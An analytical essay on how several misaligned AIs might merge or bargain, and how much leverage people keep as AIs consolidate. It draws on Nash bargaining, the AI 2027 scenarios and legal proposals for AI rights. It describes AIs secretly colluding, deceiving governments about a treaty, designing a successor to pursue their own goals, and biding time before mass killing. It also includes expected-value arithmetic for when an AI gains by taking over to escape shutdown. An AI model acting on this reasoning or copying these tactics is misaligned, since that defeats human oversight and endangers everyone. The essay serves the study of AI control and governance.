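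It is hard to see why the fragility of human values would matter less in a multipolar world, as many people feel it does, if none of the AIs shares those values exactly. If the AIs merge, the result is one agent whose values are still slightly wrong. If they divide the universe instead, one part fills up with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, which is no more useful to people than paperclips alone. Competition might keep each AI from pursuing its goals to an extreme, but an AI limited to half the paperclips it wanted would still be making paperclips instead of things people value.

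Several AIs could do better if they made different mistakes. Imagine that people need health, freedom, company, variety and truth, and that a life missing even one of these is worthless to them. Each of five AIs has learned to value four of these things and has missed a different one. If the AIs divide the universe, each AI's share lacks the thing it missed. Suppose instead that each AI scores a world by multiplying the amounts of the four things it values, and that they merge into one AI that maximizes the sum of the five scores. With one unit of resources, the merged AI gets 5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.008 by providing all five things equally, but only 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, by splitting the unit equally among four. It therefore provides all five, and people are better off than if the AIs had stayed separate.

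The example is artificial. It would fail if the AIs had all missed the same thing, which shared training makes more likely. It might also fail if their mistakes were extra desires instead of omissions, because a merged AI that inherited five different extra desires could spend most of its resources on them.

An AI that didn't match people's values exactly might also be safe if it cared, even slightly, about people getting what they themselves wanted, because it could ask them about anything it had missed. With five AIs, people might need only one like this, provided it had enough weight in the merger to secure them a modest share.

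## What leverage do people keep while AIs consolidate?

People could get a share of what a union of AIs produces if one of the AIs cares about them, or if the AIs need something that people can withhold. In the second case, people's leverage depends on how much the AIs would lose without it. A government that controls an AI's electricity has a lot of leverage if the AI has no other supply, and almost none once the AI has built its own power stations.

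People's leverage will probably shrink as AIs consolidate. Before AIs can make binding commitments to one another, people own the chips and the power stations, and a company can legally delete its AI. While the AIs negotiate a merger, they may still need people to make hardware or consent to the deal. Once the AIs hand their resources to a joint successor or a strong enforcer, people may control very little that it needs.

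### What bargaining would give people

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide what they can make together. If they can pass value freely between them, and each cares equally about every unit, the Nash bargaining solution gives each party what it would get without a deal plus half the surplus. Let S be the total they can make together, and let d_P and d_A be what people and AIs would each get without a deal. People then receive

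d_P + (S − d_P − d_A)/2.

Suppose AIs can make 80 units without people, people can make 5 without AIs, and together they can make 100. The surplus is 15, and splitting it evenly gives people 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 units. If the AIs could make 99 alone and people could make nothing, the surplus would be 1 and people would get 0.5.

The table uses these two cases for the later stages and adds an equally invented one for the period before AIs can bind themselves.

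| Stage | AIs alone | People alone | Together | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AIs can bind themselves | 10 | 40 | 100 | 65 |
| While they negotiate | 80 | 5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| After the handover | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |

People lose leverage partly because the AIs need them less, and partly because they have let their own skills and industries lapse and can do less by themselves. Each unit of output that people can still produce alone adds half a unit to what they get from bargaining, and so does each unit that the AIs can't produce without them.

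If the 100 units stood for the Sun's entire output, even 0.5 would be plenty for most human wants. But the formula predicts only what the parties would agree to, and the agreement does little for people if the AIs can take the half unit back afterwards.

The formula also treats the AIs as a single party, while separate AIs would have to compete for what people own. Suppose people own the only power stations, either of two AIs could turn the electricity into 100 units, and nobody can make anything without a deal. Each AI would outbid any offer under 100 rather than lose the electricity to its rival, so people can sell it for nearly 100. If the AIs agree to bid as one, people get only 50. The AIs together gain about 50 units without becoming any more capable, so they have a reason to unite even if they don't fear war.

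If the AIs care about people, people get more than the formula implies. In the last row of the table, for example, the same bargaining rule would give people 5 units instead of 0.5 if the AIs valued each unit that went to people at 90% of a unit of their own.

An earlier promise could help even more. If the AIs had irrevocably set aside 20 units for people while the AIs still needed people, they would receive those units after the handover, when they had nothing left to offer. But people have the most leverage before AIs can make a binding promise, and less to offer in return by the time AIs can.

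### Before AIs can bind themselves

For now, the law gives people leverage over AIs. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AIs are the property of the companies that make them, and a company may copy, modify, limit or destroy its AI at will. If the AI resisted, governments would almost certainly help the company. Contracts between people and AIs are "unenforceable at best". A contract between two AIs would presumably have no more legal force, and the company that owns either AI could end it by retraining or deleting that AI.

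Shutting an AI down would also be most effective at this stage. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, the American AI Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027. It holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug", and instead builds influence by giving good advice and trading favours. In the scenario, that month is probably the last in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

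But people may not use their leverage while they have it. Two months earlier in the scenario, the committee overseeing Agent-5's predecessor sees evidence that the AI is working against its makers, and votes 6–4 to keep using it. One reason is that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Real companies face the same incentive, because switching off their best AI would give their competitors a lead. Companies and governments must therefore coordinate before they use their leverage.

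The power to shut an AI down can also give it a reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward each period and discounts later rewards. If the AI earns 1 unit per period, values each period's reward 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period of permanent shutdown, it expects about 50 units from cooperating. Taking over removes the shutdown risk, so it then expects 99 units, minus whatever it gives up to take over. It therefore gains by taking over if it gives up less than about 49 units. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.1% per period, that threshold would fall to about 8 units.

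Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If half of them failed and left the AI with nothing, an attempt would be worth only 49.5 units, slightly less than cooperating, even if the fighting itself caused the AI no losses. He also assumes that the risk of shutdown stays the same however the AI behaves. If people shut down only AIs that misbehaved, the others would have much less reason to fight.

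Companies may find it hard to make this distinction. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80%. If the company will replace the AI anyway, the threat of shutdown no longer gives the AI a reason to behave well.

Saklakov's calculation covers a single AI, but a union of AIs could make a takeover more attractive. If a takeover cost 200 units, no AI in the 1% example would attempt it alone. If five AIs split the cost equally, each would bear 40 units, and all five would gain.

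### While the AIs negotiate

AIs that can bind themselves to a deal may still need people to carry it out. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, three AIs negotiate a settlement. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have goals of their own, and Elara-3 serves the United States. They agree to design Consensus-1 to enforce the settlement, and it must run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until the chips are ready, people shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, and post inspectors in the data centres.

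People have leverage in this scenario because the plan fails if they refuse to cooperate. But even cooperating throws the economy into disarray, and refusing might start a world war. Their threat to refuse is less convincing because carrying it out could hurt them too.

Under the deal, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets Earth and the remaining quarter of space for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, and shortly before the talks they had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They still get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 dislikes the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

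Nash's rule gives a similar result. When the parties don't value every unit equally, it picks the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility. Suppose people and AIs have 100 units to divide and get nothing without a deal. The AIs value every unit equally, while people's utility is the square root of their amount, x. The rule then maximises

√x × (100 − x),

which gives people about 33 units instead of 50. People who are more afraid of ending up with nothing get a worse bargain, even if they control just as much as the other side.

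Consent also protects only the people who know what they are agreeing to. Elara-3 reports the whole deal to the White House, which approves it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the arms control treaty but not about the division of space. These governments accept Consensus-1 because the AIs easily deceive them into thinking the treaty is much narrower than it is, and because they see few alternatives to war. Some of them later lose power when Elara-3 helps overthrow authoritarian regimes.

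### Could human control become a handicap?

Elara-3 could join the settlement because the White House approved it. An AI that must stay under human control afterwards could be in a worse position. As Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way.

If four of five AIs can merge and the fifth can't, the fifth faces a union that has four times its resources and no longer wastes any on internal conflict. The people who control the fifth AI could keep it corrigible and let it fall behind, or give up control so it could join. Dai took this as a reason to be pessimistic about some approaches to AI safety.

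One way around the problem is to make people parties to the merger. The corrigible AI would negotiate on behalf of its overseers, who would decide for themselves whether to give up their power to shut down the successor in return for a guaranteed share or a vote. The AI would remain obedient throughout, and the merger could go ahead, which would keep the AI competitive. But once the overseers signed, they would lose the control that had made the AI safe. They could no longer fix a flaw in the successor or a clause they had misunderstood.

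Alternatively, the corrigible AI and its overseers could insist that the merged AI be corrigible too. The other AIs might agree if they gained enough from merging. Suppose one of them would get 25 units outside the union and 30 inside it, but nothing if it joined and people then shut the union down. It would join if it thought the chance of a shutdown was 10%, because its expected gain from joining would be 27 units, but not if it thought the chance was 20%, because its expected gain would fall to 24. People could make corrigibility easier to accept by agreeing to shut the union down only for specified reasons. They would be in the best position to insist on corrigibility while they still controlled chips that the other AIs needed.

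A union that people can switch off may not bind its members firmly enough. Suppose an American AI and a Chinese AI merge while they are evenly matched, because each fears falling behind later. If either government can shut the merged AI down, either can end the deal as soon as it expects to do better without it, so the merger no longer solves the commitment problem. The two governments could require both signatures for a shutdown, but then a dangerous union would need to win over only one of them to survive.

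Dai also considered AIs that are corrigible in different ways. An AI that obeys Washington and an AI that obeys Beijing could merge only if their successor had a rule for conflicting orders. The two governments might be able to write a rule for a few foreseeable cases, for example by having the successor ignore any order to attack either country. A complete rule would have to settle nearly every dispute the governments might have.

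According to the 2026 scenario, deferring to people also slows an AI down. But needing their consent could occasionally help it in a negotiation. A trade union official who needs a members' vote to accept a pay cut can refuse one more convincingly than an official who can decide alone. Similarly, an AI that cannot give up human control without its overseers' consent might be able to hold out, but only if the other AIs needed it enough to wait.

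### After the handover

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people go from having considerable leverage to having none. In 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI persuades its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control over factories and armed forces.

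By 2029, the arms race has alarmed the whole world, and the two AIs propose a peace settlement in which a joint successor, called Consensus-1, will replace them. It will supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The superpowers agree, and international monitors watch as the United States replaces the chips that ran Agent-5. But the AIs have designed Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals, with almost no concern for people.

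People consented to this handover, but their consent protected them very little. The monitors could check that the new chips had replaced the old ones, but they couldn't determine Consensus-1's goals. The governments relied on the two AIs for advice about the deal, and those AIs had created the arms race that made peace so attractive. If the governments had refused, their armies would still have depended on AIs they couldn't trust.

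The handover was also hard to reverse. In the scenario, if one side backs out when 30% of its hardware already runs the successor, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of its opponent's hardware. This deters the AIs from breaking their agreement, but it would work just as well against a government that changed its mind.

Afterwards, a few niche industries still sell goods to the robot economy, and everyone else either pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income. Withholding these goods would hardly affect Consensus-1. It waits before attacking because its chance of success rises as it gains power, and people trust it more with every peaceful week. In mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

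Those peaceful weeks should not have reassured anyone much, because a union would behave well whether it meant well or was waiting for a better moment to attack. If both kinds would certainly behave well for the first year, a year of good behaviour is no evidence about which kind it is.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can't show that any of this is likely. It compares guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Gatlen doubts that the two AIs would reach a deal. Consensus-1 returns in the 2026 follow-up, but this isn't independent support, because its author borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations, and ran into problems with both. He was unsure whether this revealed something about the world or only his own lack of imagination.

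### Agreeing to share power in advance

Under some proposals, people would use their leverage before they lose it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to dramatically speed up research.

One reason to start negotiating early is that nobody yet knows who will be ahead. Suppose two countries are competing for 100 units, and each country's utility is the square root of what it gets. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each would accept any guaranteed share above 25 units, so many deals are possible. Once one has a 95% chance of winning, it will refuse anything below about 90.

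The 2026 scenario illustrates the danger of delaying an agreement. Agent-4 offers itself to dozens of governments that fear American domination. The United States only then offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept its inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4. An earlier agreement might have removed much of the fear that Agent-4 exploited.

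MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This makes it harder for one company or government to seize control, but it could also make an emergency shutdown harder. If one country hosted all of a dangerous union's hardware and had a 70% chance of shutting it down in time, that would be the chance of stopping the union completely. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the hardware and each had an independent 70% chance, the chance that all five would act in time would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, though the chance that at least one would is over 99%. Spreading the hardware out therefore makes people more likely to weaken a union at least partly, but less likely to stop it entirely.

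Agreements between governments protect people from one another, but they protect people from AIs only if the AIs that run the armies and data centres carry them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI might make such compliance possible, for instance by letting two countries verifiably restrict their automated forces to obey a treaty. They add that such a treaty could last indefinitely even if both countries came to regret it, so an early agreement with bad terms might be worse than a late one.

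### Giving AIs a stake in human institutions

People would give up some of their present leverage by granting AIs legal rights, in the hope of needing less of it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* centres on a prisoner's dilemma in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Each gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

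Threatening to punish the AI for attacking wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Nor would a contract not to attack, because the victim wouldn't survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. If future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side, peace would be worth more than 5,000, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. For peace to hold, each side would still have to expect the other to stay peaceful, because attacking remains the better response to an attack.

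Rights would also make AIs easier to regulate. A fine can deter a corporation because the corporation has assets, and it can deter an AI only if the AI owns something too.

But the value of trade would have to stay high. If it fell from 2,500 to 1,500, peace would be worth only 4,500 and attacking would again be the better option. Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best. An AI that can do either 1,000 units of research or 10 units of bookkeeping in an hour gives up 100 units of research for each unit of bookkeeping, so it should be willing to pay a person anything less than that for each unit. It would stop once it could build a bookkeeping machine for less than the person charged. A union that produced everything it needed itself would reach that point sooner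 than separate AIs.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, under which AIs would own their parameters and the computers they need to exist, and nobody could take this property away. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to such a legal order partly because it would protect them from one another. As with Assadi's case for property rights, this reason disappears once the AIs form a binding union. By then, people would already have given away the hardware and the power to shut the AIs down.

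*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AIs to cooperate, and that the law could still let people take an AI offline temporarily, since this might do it no lasting harm. People could then interrupt a suspicious deal between AIs without destroying them. An AI might resist anyway if its rivals would use the interruption to get ahead.

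MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rights might make AIs less inclined to deceive people and seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly, but that a takeover would also be easier for AIs that already owned a great deal. People could reduce this danger by letting AIs own money while restricting how many chips or robots they could buy, though an AI with enough money might find human owners willing to act for it.

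### Human approval of agreements between AIs

Governments could also forbid AIs to bind themselves to one another without human approval. Ownership already lets a company inspect and cancel its AI's agreements, but it doesn't require the company to look for them. A statute or company policy in force in late 2026 may impose that duty.

People couldn't review every exchange of data or computing time between millions of AIs, so a rule of this kind would have to require approval for only some deals, such as those that transfer control of hardware, change an AI's goals or create a successor. AIs could try to avoid review by splitting a large transfer into thousands of small ones, so the rule would have to apply to their combined total. It would also depend on people finding out about the deals. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated for two months before the company understood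 how much the coordination mattered.

Reviewers would need enough time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier. A law could impose a minimum waiting period, but the delay might be dangerous if the AIs were on the brink of war.

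They would also need to know what goals a proposed successor was designed to pursue. Governments approved both versions of Consensus-1, but each time most of them had seen only a description supplied by the AIs. Reviewers could demand the full design and have AIs with no stake in the deal check it, if they could find such AIs. But they might learn little even from the full design if they had no way to read a neural network's goals.

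Finally, people would have to be able to refuse. If a successor could overpower everyone else once it controlled 40% of the world's AI hardware, a vote at 50% would be too late to stop it. The vote would have to happen well before 40%, while people could still withhold the remaining chips from it.
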